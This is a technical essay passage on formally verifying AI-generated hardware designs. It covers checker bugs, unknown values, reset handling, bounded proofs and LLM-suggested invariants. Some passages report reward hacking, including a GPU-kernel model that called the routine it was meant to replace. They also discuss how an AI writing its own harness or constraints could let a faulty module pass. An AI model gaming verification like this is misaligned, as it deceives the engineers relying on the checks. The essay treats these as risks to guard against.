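The expression (a + b) >> 1, which averages two numbers, is valid in both C++ and SystemVerilog. With 8-bit inputs of 255 each, C++ computes 510 in a wider type and halves it to 255. SystemVerilog, if the result is also 8 bits wide, drops the carry, keeps 254 and halves it to 127. An AI model that copies the line from the reference into the RTL introduces a bug. Nearly half of all input pairs add up to 256 or more and expose the bug, but a test that uses only small numbers will miss it.

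A checker can make the same mistake. *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* (Kubavat, 2026) describes a tool that converts RTL into SystemC and checks the result. The first version of the checker interpreted the C++ by SystemVerilog's rules and passed two faulty models, one of them this average. Kubavat discovered the problem only after compiling and running the models. The rewritten checker applies the rules of C++. In a test with 281 small edits to type conversions, 17 changed a model's behaviour, and the checker accepted none of those 17.

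A proof also covers only the output bits that the tool compares. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) checked a PyTorch model against a circuit that multiplies and adds pairs of 8-bit numbers. The two were equivalent with 8-bit outputs but differed with 32-bit outputs, because the circuit sign-extended its intermediate values differently.

C also has operations with no defined result, including signed overflow, division by zero, and shifts by at least the full width of a number. A compiler may handle these in any way, so tests with one compiler can pass by luck. The multiplier's reference can contain a signed overflow. If a and b are unsigned 16-bit numbers, C normally converts both to signed 32-bit numbers before multiplying. Their product can reach about 4.29 billion, but a signed 32-bit number can hold only about 2.15 billion. Converting a to an unsigned 32-bit number first prevents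 the overflow. Kubavat had made this mistake in a reference model, and testing had never revealed it. The new checker found it because it requires a proof that no undefined operation can occur.

### Rounding, loops and smaller proofs

Floating-point circuits must also round correctly. Suppose a result can keep three binary digits after the point. The exact value 1.0101 lies halfway between 1.010 and 1.011, and the usual rule picks the one that ends in 0. The value 1.01010001 is slightly above halfway, so it must round up to 1.011. A circuit that discards the last few digits too early rounds both values to 1.010. SoftFloat, a C library from Berkeley that implements the IEEE 754 floating-point standard, is a common reference for such details.

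Loops are easy to check if the number of passes is fixed. Zhu and colleagues proved that a bubble sort in C++ matches a sorting circuit for eight numbers that uses a different algorithm. If the number of passes depends on the data, the tool needs an upper limit, and someone must show that no input exceeds it. Recursion causes a similar problem. Intel's published C model of an approximate-reciprocal instruction calls itself, so Tiemeyer and colleagues unrolled the recursion by hand and used a software checker to prove the change safe.

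Large proofs often fail unless engineers split them up. Tiemeyer and colleagues compared SoftFloat with an independent floating-point library written in Verilog. The proof for addition took 6 seconds at 16 bits, 60 seconds at 32 bits and 34 minutes at 64 bits. Multiplication was too hard to check in one piece, because the two models handle very small numbers at different points in the calculation. They treated infinities, zeros and ordinary numbers as separate cases and proved that the cases cover every input. For ordinary numbers, they proved that both models multiply the same digits, then that the products match, and finally that matching products lead to the same rounded result.

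In *Equivalence Checking a Floating-point Unit against a High-level C Model*, Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues (2016) split the inputs in a similar way to check part of an ARM graphics processor. They used hw-cbmc, an academic tool that combines the C program and the circuit into one formula. The circuits for the minimum and maximum of two numbers gave different results from ARM's C model when both inputs were NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0).

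Inconclusive results are "very common", according to Morini and colleagues. Engineers then write intermediate designs between the reference and the circuit and prove each neighbouring pair equivalent. The team's tool, Roverify, generates these designs automatically by applying small rewrites to two RTL versions. On one Intel multiplier, a commercial checker had produced no result after 24 hours. With the intermediate designs, the whole process took a quarter of a second. *ROVER* (2024) describes an optimiser that records its rewrites, sometimes hundreds of them, so that a checker can confirm them one at a time.

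A software reference can make a proof easier or harder. Olmos and colleagues verified a 16-bit multiplier against a C++ model in just over three minutes, while a property checker timed out after 24 hours. For a 64-bit error-correcting circuit, the property checker finished in about four and a half hours, but the C++ comparison timed out. Olmos and colleagues suspect that the C++ model was too abstract and so had too little in common with the circuit.

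### FormalRTL's repair loop

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRTL*, use the reference model to guide an AI as well as to check its work. The system takes a C program and a written specification and proceeds as follows:

1. A compiler finds the program's functions and the calls between them. GPT-4.1 then writes a short specification for each function.
2. Starting with functions that call no others, GPT-5 writes an RTL module for each one. It also writes a harness, the code that connects the module to its C function, requires equal outputs and sets the latency.
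3. The hw-cbmc tool checks whether the module and the function are equivalent.
4. If they differ, a program strips the counterexample down to the signals that disagree. A language model uses this to write a patch, and the check runs again, up to 20 times.
5. Once a module passes, the modules that depend on it can use it.

The researchers ran each of 23 modules 20 times. The modules were 16-bit floating-point units from SoftFloat and units for HiFloat8, an 8-bit format used in Huawei's AI chips. On average, 49 percent of runs passed on the first attempt and 96 percent eventually passed.

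| Module | RTL lines, with submodules | First attempt | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit adder, top level | 1,130 | 65% | 100% |
| 16-bit adder, part for equal signs | 576 | 35% | 85% |
| 16-bit adder, part for opposite signs | 700 | 5% | 95% |
| 16-bit multiplier, top level | 566 | 15% | 95% |
| HiFloat8 adder | 818 | 70% | 100% |
| HiFloat8 adder, with registers | 982 | 20% | 70% |
| HiFloat8 multiplier | 684 | 95% | 100% |
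| HiFloat8 multiplier, with registers | 757 | 60% | 80% |

A failure in this table means the system produced no verified module within 20 repairs. The figures for top-level modules overstate how often a complete run would succeed, because each run starts with submodules that have already passed. The 16-bit adder needs both parts listed under it, so a complete run would succeed at most about 81 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.95).

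Splitting the task helped. A model that had to write the whole 16-bit adder at once never succeeded, even with a similar number of repairs. Counterexamples also helped, and without them the final success rate on one HiFloat8 module fell from 95 to 55 percent.

FormalRTL's designs were correct but not efficient. Its HiFloat8 multiplier was 37 percent larger than an engineer's, and the multiplier's slowest path was 85 percent longer. Its 16-bit multiplier was 21 percent larger, with a slowest path 42 percent longer. This may be partly because the circuits inherit the structure of a program written as software. Engineers or another AI could still optimise the verified version, using the original as a reference.

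All the test cases are datapath blocks, which calculate a result from their inputs. Li and colleagues leave complex control logic to future work. A memory controller, for example, has to respond to requests in an unpredictable order, which a function from inputs to a result doesn't describe well.

The harness is the weak point of this method because the AI under test writes it. A harness that allows only some inputs or omits an output could let a faulty module pass. Li and colleagues give the AI worked examples to make its harnesses reliable, but a person or a fixed program could write them instead. Olmos and colleagues generate their harnesses from a table of ports, delays and conditions.

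### A reference model in RTL

Engineers can avoid differences between C and hardware by writing the reference in RTL too. Mohanty, Viswambharan and Gadde (2025), in *Formal that "Floats" High*, checked an open-source 32-bit floating-point adder this way. They argue that C models take effort to maintain and that translation introduces mismatches. They proved separately that the circuit and the reference align the two numbers identically and that, if they do, they also produce the same rounded sum.

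The proof needed only two handwritten properties and took 0.07 seconds. The check found real faults in the adder, such as choosing the wrong operand as the larger one when the exponents were equal. It also caught all eight faults that the team had planted.

The proof is fast largely because the reference follows the same steps as the circuit. The two are therefore more likely to reflect the same misunderstanding than a circuit and a separately written C program. The main theorem covers only normalised numbers, which exclude infinities, NaNs and the very smallest values. ARM's bug affected only NaNs, so a theorem with this restriction would have missed it.

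### Wrong verdicts from commercial checkers

All of these methods assume that the checker itself is correct. Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues, in *Who checks the checkers?*, tested that assumption on three major commercial tools, whose names they withhold because of the licence terms. Their program, Equifuzz, works like this:

1. It starts with a constant and applies random operations, such as additions, bit selections and conversions between number types, to build a small SystemC program with no inputs.
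2. It compiles and runs the program to get the correct answer, N.
3. It asks the checker whether the program is equivalent to a circuit that always outputs N. Any reply except "equivalent" is a likely bug.

This procedure finds only correct circuits that the checker rejects, but the rejection often includes the incorrect output the checker expected. The researchers then ran the checker on a circuit that produces this output, and it reported the circuit as equivalent.

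In one case, a program stored -1 as a 10-bit number with two bits after the binary point, then converted it to an 8-bit unsigned integer. The conversion should drop the two fractional bits and leave eight ones, or 255. The checker instead kept the lowest eight bits of 1111111100, so it accepted a circuit that outputs 252.

Equifuzz exposed 16 bugs in equivalence checkers over nine months. Nine led a checker to declare designs equivalent when they were not, including three cases where the SystemC program was invalid and the checker should have refused it. The other seven made a checker reject correct designs or valid programs. The vendors of two of the tools had confirmed 12 of the bugs by publication. All the bugs appeared only when a program combined two or three operations, which may explain why the vendors' tests of single features had missed them. The test programs had no inputs and little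 control flow, so the tools may well contain other bugs.

Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, is "not fully sold" on how dangerous bugs in verification tools are. This doubt is reasonable for designs written by people, because a designer's mistake would have to coincide with the checker's. In a repair loop like FormalRTL's, however, the checker's bug can cause the design error. If an AI wrote a correct circuit that outputs 255, the faulty checker would reject it and supply a counterexample with the value 252. The AI would then change the circuit to output 252, and the checker would pass it.

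### Second tools, certificates and repairs

The easiest safeguard is to run every counterexample through the compiled reference program before giving it to the AI. In the case above, the program would return 255, showing that the checker was wrong. This doesn't help when a checker passes a faulty design on the first run, because there is no counterexample to test.

A second checker with different bugs could catch some of those cases. EquivFusion is a free candidate for datapath blocks and can use three solvers. Changing the solver would not have fixed the conversion to 252, because the checker had misread the program before any solving began. Tools that share the code for reading a language also share its bugs. Kubavat used svlang to read the language for the converter and for both sides of the proof, so the proof could not have found the three svlang bugs that simulation exposed. A neural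 network cannot yet serve as the second checker. Zheng and colleagues report that DeepRTL2, which predicts whether two designs are equivalent, is right 68 percent of the time.

Certificates also would not reveal that a checker had misread the program, and some strong checkers cannot produce them. ABC's sequential checker moves registers and resynthesises the logic before starting the proof, and *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026) calls certificates for this process "non-trivial, if not infeasible".

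In *QiMeng-TheoremV*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) take certification further by having AI agents write the whole equivalence proof for Lean, a proof assistant with a small core program that checks every step. The agents invented two intermediate models for a floating-point divider. One performs the circuit's digit-by-digit division on whole numbers, and the other defines the exact quotient and its rounding. The system proved floating-point and matrix units equivalent to their reference models where commercial checkers had timed out. It also found that PicoRV32, a small RISC-V processor, handles the FENCE instruction incorrectly. Users still have to trust the programs that translate Verilog and C into Lean.

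Pardalos and colleagues are exploring a checker that is itself proved correct, but so far it handles only very simple circuits without memory. Meanwhile, vendors can fix the bugs that others report, and Donaldson writes that they have fixed the ones found with Equifuzz. Each new release can introduce new bugs, so vendors would need to repeat such tests every time. Designs that passed on an older release are not rechecked when the tool is fixed, so their owners should run those checks again.

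## Unknown values and behaviour left unspecified

Even a checker with no bugs can pass a circuit that will fail, because the reference may leave part of the behaviour unspecified. Designers often do this on purpose, so that the checker doesn't reject valid alternatives. In Verilog, they write X for a value that may be either 0 or 1. An optimiser can use this freedom to save gates, but doing so may change behaviour that the rest of the chip relies on.

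A Verilog signal can have four values: 0, 1, Z (nothing is driving the wire) and X. A simulator uses X for a value it cannot predict, such as the contents of a register before reset, an unconnected input, or a read past the end of an array. Sutherland explains in *I'm Still In Love With My X!* that X does not correspond to anything in real silicon. When a designer assigns X to a signal, a synthesis tool treats it as a don't-care and picks whichever value gives a better circuit. *The Simulation Semantics of Synthesisable Verilog* (2025), which formally defines part of the language, describes the role of X as difficult to explain succinctly.

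### Where simulation and hardware disagree

Consider a line of code that selects one of two inputs:

if (sel) y = a; else y = b;

If sel is X, a Verilog simulator always takes the "else" branch, so y equals b. In hardware, sel is either 0 or 1, so y could equal a or b. Sutherland compares the simulated RTL, a simulated NAND-gate version of the circuit, and real hardware when sel is unknown:

| a | b | y in RTL simulation | y in gate simulation | y in hardware |
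|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | X | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | X | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |

When a and b differ, the RTL simulation gives a definite value although the hardware could produce either. Engineers call this X-optimism, and it can hide bugs. Sutherland's example is a program counter, the register that holds the address of a processor's next instruction. Its code loads a new address if an input called loadN is 0, and otherwise adds 1. The processor never needs to load an address, so its designer leaves loadN unconnected. In simulation, the unknown value always leads to the "otherwise" branch, so the counter works. On a real chip, the unconnected input may read as 0, and the counter would then load a meaningless address at every clock tick.

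The gate simulation makes the opposite error, called X-pessimism, when a and b are both 1. The output must then be 1 whatever sel is, but the simulator reports X because it doesn't track where an X came from. The circuit uses both sel and its inverse, and the simulator marks both as X without recording that exactly one of them is 1. For the same reason, it computes "a AND NOT a" as X when a is unknown, although the answer is always 0. X-pessimism mostly wastes time, because engineers have to investigate unknowns that the hardware would resolve. *Be Optimistic About Xcelium's New X-Pessimism App!* (Sherer, 2023) describes a Cadence product for removing these unknowns.

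Formal tools can try both 0 and 1 for every X (an unknown or unspecified value). *The Dangers of Living with an X* (Turpin, 2003) explains that property checkers can do this throughout a design. Equivalence checkers normally do it only for the new circuit. Where the reference has an X, they accept either value from the new circuit.

### Conformance in one direction

With don't-cares, an equivalence checker checks whether the new circuit always does something that the reference allows, rather than whether the two circuits are the same. YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation*, the manual page for the open-source checker EQY, calls this safe replacement, meaning that every output sequence of the new circuit must be compatible with one that the reference can produce from the same inputs. The relation is not symmetric, so swapping the two designs can change the result.

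Two circuits can both conform to a reference and still differ from each other. Slightly simplified, an example of Turpin's has inputs i1 and i2 and this case statement:

- for inputs 10, o1 = 0
- for inputs 11, o1 = 1
- default, o1 = X

The default covers inputs 00 and 01. Either output is allowed for each, so four functions conform: i1 AND i2, i2 alone, i1 XNOR i2, and (NOT i1) OR i2. For inputs 01, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, but both pass the check.

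Suppose the next line of code sets a second output, o2, to 0 if o1 is 1, and to i2 otherwise. In RTL simulation, inputs 01 make o1 unknown, so the simulator takes the "otherwise" branch and o2 becomes 1. A test that o2 can reach both 0 and 1 therefore passes. But if the circuit implements o1 as i2, o2 is always 0. The same is true for (NOT i1) OR i2, so half of the conforming circuits fail a test that the RTL passed. The synthesis tool that Turpin used chose o1 = i2, and two commercial equivalence checkers passed the result at their default settings. This result was correct under the checkers' rule, because the fault lies in the RTL. Turpin says the paper's examples reflect real problems at ARM, but adds that no netlist had shown this kind of fault when the company began to look for it.

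A stricter setting catches this fault by also trying both values for each X in the reference, but it raises false alarms about any X that can never occur in operation. Turpin recommends running the strict comparison first and accepting a pass from the looser one only after proving that every X behind the difference is unreachable.

A third setting, which in 2003 was the default in one of the two checkers, lets an X on either side match anything. This is dangerous for rewrites because an AI could replace an output that was always 0 with X, synthesis could then turn the X into 1, and both checks would pass. The one-way rule prevents this by forbidding an X in the new design where the reference has a 0.

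X-pessimism can make even a one-way check less strict. EQY evaluates the reference using rules close to those of simulation. If the reference outputs "a AND NOT a", and a is an uninitialised register, the result is X. Unless an earlier step has simplified the expression, a new circuit that outputs 1 could then pass, although the original hardware would always output 0. YosysHQ warns users to verify the properties they rely on under these same rules, since a property that holds in ordinary two-valued logic may not hold in the new circuit.

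### Registers without a reset

Designers often leave wide data registers without a reset because the reset wiring takes up area. These registers hold arbitrary values at power-up, which is harmless if the circuit always writes to them before reading them.

The check that Kubavat describes, like other register-by-register checks, proves equivalence only for runs in which the RTL and the netlist start in the same state. If the RTL misbehaves for some start values, a faithful netlist will misbehave too and still pass. The chip may then work after one power-up and fail after another.

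The result of a check also depends on how the checker handles start values. Ghorab and colleagues judged NotSoTiny with the Yosys command equiv_induct, which, like the GateTruth checks, leaves simulation to confirm that the designs start in equivalent states. A module that differs from the reference only in the start values written into its code could therefore pass. YosysHQ's *Equivalence checking* lists modelling of undefined values as an option that users must switch on.

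At Intel, KiranKumar and colleagues check whether a design's outputs depend on its start values by comparing the design with itself. They first set all the registers without a reset to 0 in both copies, and the comparison should pass. They then let those registers start with any values, independently in each copy. If the outputs can now differ, some start value affects an output, and the counterexample shows which one.

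A quicker version starts all these registers at 0 in one copy and at 1 in the other. It finds the easy bugs but misses some combinations, as KiranKumar and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if an output is r₁ XOR r₂ and neither register has a reset, the output is 0 in both copies and the check passes. In hardware, one register may start at 0 and the other at 1, which makes the output 1.

AI optimisers may make such problems more common. *PRISM* (2026) uses language models to reduce the area, power and delay of RTL, and one of its rewriting strategies is to remove redundant reset assignments. If a removed assignment was needed, a check that starts every register at 0 can miss the change, because the register already has its reset value.

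*Arch* (2026) presents a hardware language, meant for AI use, in which the designer declares in the code whether a register has a reset and can name a "valid" signal that marks when its data matters. The simulator reports the first read of a register that nothing has written. An equivalence checker can use the same declaration to ignore the register while "valid" is 0, which avoids the false alarms that clock gating causes. But the proof then assumes the declaration is correct, so if an AI declares the wrong signal, the checker will ignore the resulting bug.

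### Promises to the synthesis tool

Verilog designers can add comments that simulators ignore but synthesis tools treat as instructions. With "full_case", the designer asserts that the listed cases are the only ones that occur. In a teaching example from LSU, a circuit accepts four commands, and with this directive the synthesis tool leaves out the logic that checks one command bit. An unlisted command would then act like one of the four. With "parallel_case", the designer asserts that no two cases apply at once, so the tool can leave out the logic that decides which one takes priority.

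Turpin describes a fault of this kind in a circuit that sets the two-bit size of a bus transfer. The circuit has four select lines, and only one should be 1 at a time. Line 0 selects the value 10 and line 3 selects 01. If both are 1, the simulated RTL gives priority to line 0 and outputs 10. The netlist has no priority logic, so it combines the two values with OR and outputs 11, which the bus does not allow. The netlist still passes equivalence checking if engineers set the checker to obey the same directives. ARM found the fault before shipping, by trying to prove that the size is never 11.

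Cummings (1999) warned in *"full_case parallel_case", the Evil Twins* that the full_case and parallel_case directives can send faulty designs to manufacture. SystemVerilog later added the keywords "unique" and "priority", which let designers make similar promises in the language itself. Cummings writes in *SystemVerilog-2009 Enhancements* that the 2009 version of these keywords helps simulators identify more bugs, but a simulator still checks the promises only on the inputs it is given.

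### Constraints that leave out real inputs

A constraint limits which inputs the checker considers. Engineers need constraints because otherwise a tool reports failures on inputs that never occur, or takes too long. When Intel's graphics designers add an instruction to an execution unit, they constrain the inputs so that the new instruction never appears, then prove that the other instructions behave as they did in the old design. This is a sensible check for the old instructions, but it excludes every input sequence that contains the new one, so the proof will still pass if the new instruction corrupts an old one that follows it.

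An equivalence proof can exclude behaviour that a redesign changes, as in Gorodecky (2026), *MAC units for a 2x2 int8 systolic array on Tiny Tapeout*. The original unit multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds a third to form a 16-bit sum, then limits the result to 8 bits. Engineers can read the upper half of the sum at debug address 3. One redesign shortens the chip's slowest path by 14 percent by never computing the full sum, so address 3 returns something else. The equivalence proof excludes that address. Gorodecky discloses this, and few users would miss the feature, but a reviewer could easily overlook a more important exclusion in a long list of constraints.

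The source of the constraints is a particular concern when a design is AI-generated. The Yosys equivalence commands have an option that applies all the assumptions found in the design. If an AI agent wrote those assumptions, it has helped decide which inputs the check covers. In the extreme case, contradictory constraints exclude every input, so any design passes.

### Why a wide search uses the freedom

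Removing a requirement can never increase the area of the smallest acceptable circuit, and often reduces it. A thorough optimiser will therefore tend to drop any behaviour that needs extra gates and that the reference doesn't require. In Turpin's case statement, implementing o2 as "i1 AND i2" preserves its simulated behaviour but needs a gate, while implementing it as "i2" alone needs only a wire. A human designer who knows what o2 is for might keep the gate, but an optimiser given only the reference and the area has no basis for keeping it.

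Even without this pressure, the synthesised hardware can be unlikely to match the simulation. In another of Turpin's examples, a register stores a word with two known bits and six X's, and a later "casex" statement, in which X matches anything, tests for one particular pattern. The RTL simulation always outputs 1. Synthesis can replace the six X's with 0s and 1s in 64 ways, and 63 of them output 0. The strict comparison reports that the stored bits can differ but still reports the output as equivalent, because it treats the register's contents as free inputs.

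Engineers often want to use this freedom. *Automating Constraint-Aware Datapath Optimization using E-Graphs* (2023) describes a tool that optimizes circuits using known limits on their inputs and the conditions on each branch. It cut the area of a floating-point subtractor by 41 percent and its delay by 33 percent, and produced designs similar to those of human experts. Such optimizations are safe as long as the stated limits are true.

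Unspecified outputs can also affect what a model learns. *EARL* (2025) trains a language model to write RTL and gives the highest reward to code that passes EQY. Where the reference outputs X, any behaviour earns the full reward, so this reward does not steer the model towards the behaviour an engineer would expect.

There appears to be no published case of a chip that failed because an AI exploited a don't-care. The closest evidence comes from software. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports six ways in which a model trained by reinforcement learning to write fast code for graphics processors gamed its reward. Some programs called the existing routine they were supposed to replace, and others ran a new routine but ignored its result. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour across machine learning, including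 systems that exploited loosely specified rewards or broke unwritten constraints. Chip optimisers also search for whatever scores best, so the lack of published failures is only weak evidence that such failures won't happen.

### Closing the gaps before the search starts

The most direct defence is to specify the behaviour that the reference leaves open. Turpin advises replacing every X that can occur with a fixed value, and keeping an X only where a proof shows that it cannot occur. This may increase the circuit's area somewhat, but it speeds up verification. After ARM removed more than 5,500 X's from a processor core, an automatic property check that had taken a weekend finished in under two hours.

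Some X's are safe even when they occur. For example, a controller can safely set a counter's next value to X while idle if the counter doesn't store that value. Engineers can confirm this by proving that the counter's enable signal is 0 whenever the controller is idle.

For the remaining unknowns, engineers can use formal X-propagation checks. YosysHQ's *xprop* describes a command that can represent each signal as two ordinary bits, one for its value and one to mark it as unknown. A solver can then try to prove that the "unknown" mark never reaches an important output. *Practical Approach Using a Formal App to Detect X-Optimism-Related RTL Bugs* applied such a method to a power-management controller and an audio processor, both of which had bugs that X-optimism had hidden from simulation. Teams have to run these checks deliberately. *Tackling the Complexity Problem in Control and Datapath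 Designs with Formal Verification* lists X-propagation and sequential equivalence as separate applications in a formal tool suite, so passing one check does not mean a design has passed the other.

Intel's method of comparing a design with itself, using free start values, is the most thorough of these checks for resets. Turpin also suggests simulating with every unreset register set to 0, then to 1, or to random values, which is useful when a design is too large for Intel's proof.

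Engineers need to prove separately that a design satisfies the constraints used in equivalence checking and the assumptions given to the synthesis tool. If an equivalence check assumes that only one select line is 1 at a time, they should prove this about the circuit that drives the lines, using its real inputs. They also need to repeat the proof when an AI rewrites that circuit, because the new version may violate an assumption used to check the circuit that the lines feed.

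## Proving properties, and what to do when the proof does not finish

A rule such as "only one select line is 1 at a time" concerns a single design, so engineers can check it without a reference model. They write the rule as an assertion, and a property checker searches for a reachable state that breaks it. This may be the only formal check available for a new AI-written block, because there is no older design to compare it with. The search does not always finish, and engineers then have to decide how much to rely on a partial result.

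### A rule for an arbiter

An arbiter shares something, such as a bus, between several users. Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025), in *Large Lemma Miners*, give an example with two users, 0 and 1. Each has a request signal (req0, req1) and a grant signal (ack0, ack1). If user 1 is requesting the bus while user 0 has it, user 1 should get it at the next clock tick. In SystemVerilog, this is

assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) (req1 && ack0) |-> ##1 ack1);

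The tool tests the rule at every rising edge of the clock, except during reset. The arrow means "implies", and "##1" means "one tick later". According to Zheng and colleagues, about 80 percent of projects that use assertions write them in this language.

An assertion has to be more exact than the English sentence behind it. *AI Meets Formal* (Chen, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides from Synopsys, Nvidia and Google, shows part of a database of examples that helps a language model write assertions. One entry states in English that a request should come with a grant, without specifying when, but its assertion requires the grant in the same cycle. The arbiter above would fail that assertion because it grants a request one tick later.

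### Bounded search and IC3

The simplest way to look for a violation is to copy the circuit's logic once for each clock tick and connect the copies in a row. For k ticks, the solver gets the formula

start(s₀) AND step(s₀, s₁) AND ... AND step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) AND (bad(s₀) OR ... OR bad(sₖ))

Here s₀ to sₖ are the register contents at successive ticks, "step" describes one tick of the circuit with any permitted inputs, and "bad" marks a state that breaks the rule. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, those values are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the rule holds for the first k ticks, and the tool tries a larger k. The formula grows with each tick, and the solver's running time can grow much faster.

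The arbiter obeys its rule, so this search would never find a violation, but it would not prove that the rule always holds. That proof needs an invariant, because induction on the rule alone fails. The rule allows a state that the arbiter never reaches, but from which it would break the rule at the next tick. In this state both users are requesting and both have the grant, so all four signals are 1.

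IC3, or property-directed reachability, builds the missing invariant one fact at a time. It keeps a series of lists, and the facts in list i are true of every state the circuit can reach within i ticks. List 0 describes the start state.

1. The tool asks the solver for a state that the latest list allows and that breaks the rule or is about to.
2. If there is one, it asks whether any state allowed by the previous list leads there in one tick. If so, it asks the same about that earlier state. A chain that goes all the way back to the start state is a counterexample.
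3. If no state leads there, the tool adds a fact that excludes the state, together with as many similar states as the same argument covers.
4. When the latest list allows no more such states, the tool starts a new list and copies into it every fact that still holds one tick later.
5. If two neighbouring lists become identical, their facts hold at every tick, and the rule is proved.

For the arbiter, the tool finds the state with all four signals at 1 and searches for a state that could lead to it. None exists, because the arbiter's logic never sets both grants at the same tick. This is true whatever the requests are, so the tool drops them and records the more general fact that ack0 and ack1 are never both 1. It can't also drop ack1, because that would leave the claim that ack0 is never 1, which is false whenever user 0 has the bus. The recorded fact is true after reset, stays true at every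 tick and implies the rule, so the proof is complete.

Each IC3 query covers only one clock cycle, so the formulas stay small, but IC3 can still need an enormous number of facts. A run can therefore end with neither a proof nor a counterexample, in which case the tool reports only that it found no violation within some number of cycles.

### What a bound is worth

Suppose a chip counts clock ticks in a 32-bit register that starts at 0, and a bug corrupts an output when all the register's bits are 1. A 100-cycle check passes because, at 1 GHz, it covers only the first tenth of a microsecond. The bug appears after 2^32 - 1 ticks, about 4.3 seconds after the chip starts.

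The search would have to go about 43 million times deeper to catch it. IC3 would probably not finish either, because the only way back from a full counter to the start state is one value at a time, which takes more than four billion steps.

A small bound can still be useful if the design does everything interesting within a few cycles. *FAVA*, a tutorial at Stanford (Hsiao, Archer and Trippel, 2026), describes a check that a queue releases items in the order they arrived. For a queue with 16 entries of 8 bits each, Cadence's Jasper reached a bound of 32 cycles after five hours. If the queue accepts or releases one item per cycle, 32 cycles are just enough to fill it and empty it once. A 256-entry queue would not fill up within that bound.

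Wolf (2018), in *Formal Verification of RISC-V cores with riscv-formal*, suggests two ways to choose a depth. The first uses a "cover" statement to find the shortest run that reaches an event of interest, such as a full queue. A search with a bound below that length can't reach the event. The second is to plant bugs in the design one at a time and see how deep the search must go to find them. This is more direct, but it shows only that the bound is deep enough for bugs like the planted ones. Engineers may also combine a shallow search over all inputs with a deeper one over a restricted set.

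Counters are hard for the tools because they take many clock cycles to reach the values that matter. Memories are hard because of their size. A memory of 1,024 32-bit words stores 32,768 bits, and a bounded search has to represent all of them at every cycle. Wide datapaths are hard even when they store very little, because a multiplier is difficult for a solver even within a single cycle.

No single figure describes how large a design the tools can handle. Prover developers compare their programs at the Hardware Model Checking Competition, but Peled and colleagues note that its circuits come as netlists without the original RTL. The competition is a fair test of algorithms, but an engineer who knows the design can change the problem, so the results are a poor guide to what that engineer can prove. According to the web page for Stanford University's *FAVA* tutorial, bounded proofs remain common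 in industry, even though engineers spend a lot of time splitting up designs to raise the bounds.

After an expert broke the queue problem into parts, Jasper fully proved a queue with 256 entries of 64 bits in 9.85 minutes. That queue stores 128 times as many bits as the one where the direct attempt stalled.

### Making the problem smaller

**Cutting logic away.** An engineer can disconnect a wire from the logic that drives it and let the wire take any value, so the tool can ignore that logic. The simplified circuit can do everything the original can and more, so a proof about it also holds for the original. But a counterexample may show behavior that the original circuit cannot produce. If an engineer cuts away the logic behind ack1, the tool will report that the arbiter breaks its rule, because ack1 is now free to stay at 0.

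**Abstraction** means replacing part of the design with a simpler version that allows at least the same behaviour as the original. Wolf gives the example of a multiplier that can return anything, except that 0 times x must be 0 and 1 times x must be x. This model is enough to check that a processor sends the right numbers to the multiplier and puts the result in the right register.

YosysHQ's *Verification procedure* describes checks that abstract a memory to a single word, at an address the solver is free to choose. Because that address is arbitrary, proving that reads and writes agree there proves it for every address. This reduces the 32,768 bits above to 32, plus 10 to hold the address. A rule that relates two addresses would need two such words.

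For counters, Wolf suggests keeping only the fact that each new value is greater than the last. The 32-bit counter can then jump from 0 to its maximum in one tick, and the tool finds the bug almost immediately. But taken literally, this abstraction rules out wrapping back to 0, which the real counter does after reaching its maximum. If the bug appeared one tick later, at the wrap, the tool would miss it at any search depth, so the engineer has to allow the wrap explicitly.

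When a proof does not finish, an engineer can split the block and prove each part separately. For example, a queue may work only if the circuit that feeds it never sends an item when the queue is full. The engineer can assume this while proving the queue correct, then prove it as an assertion about the sender. The sender's proof may in turn assume that the queue signals correctly when it is full. Induction makes this circular reasoning valid if both properties hold at the start and the proof of each property at one tick relies only on the other property at earlier ticks. If the two properties rely on each other within the same tick, both proofs can pass even though both properties are false.

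Engineers can also give the tool **helper invariants**, facts such as "ack0 and ack1 are never both 1", instead of waiting for it to find them. ZipCPU (2020), the blog of an open-source processor project, reports a proof of the entire ZipCPU that holds for all time, using induction over only 8 to 18 steps. The proof takes about as much computation as the usual bounded check of 10 to 20 steps, but more human effort. The blog's author could in theory do the same for other people's processors, but would first have to understand them in more depth than their designers did.

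Relying on a person to supply invariants is a serious obstacle for AI-generated designs, which may have no human author who understands them. A language model may be able to supply the invariants instead.

### Invariants from language models

Peled and colleagues tested this on 94 tasks, each a design with a true rule that one-step induction could not prove alone. GPT-5, GPT-4o and two Claude models read the code and proposed helper invariants. EBMC, an academic model checker, then did the following:

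1. It discarded every proposal for which it found a counterexample.
2. It sorted the rest, putting those it could prove by one-step induction ahead of those that merely held for 30 cycles.
3. It added them to the rule in that order and tested whether the combination was an invariant.

Together, the models solved 82 tasks, or 87 percent. The best single setup, GPT-5 with up to five rounds of feedback, solved 68. It produced 1,053 invariants, of which 767 were correct and 435 could be proved on their own by one-step induction. Telling the models which proposals had failed helped, but showing them the counterexamples made the results worse, perhaps because the messages became too long.

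The 87 percent somewhat overstates the models' ability. Their instructions included worked answers to 17 of the tasks. They solved all 17, but only 65 (84 percent) of the other 77. The designs were also small, and many were simple loops translated from C. The models had more trouble with rules that spanned three or more ticks, and with registers that could overflow or had no initial value. The study also does not report how many of the tasks IC3 would have solved without help.

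Nvidia tried the idea on properties that had already defeated a commercial tool. Chen and colleagues report three cases, in which an agent suggested helpers and Synopsys's VC Formal checked them:

| Property | No helpers | First set of helpers | Larger set of helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 cycles after 12 hours | 4 of 10 correct; 44 cycles after 2 hours | 26 of 50 correct; proved in about 2 minutes |
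| 2 | 30 cycles after 10 hours | 4 of 10 correct; 35 cycles after 4 hours | 18 of 30 correct; 40 cycles after 4 hours |
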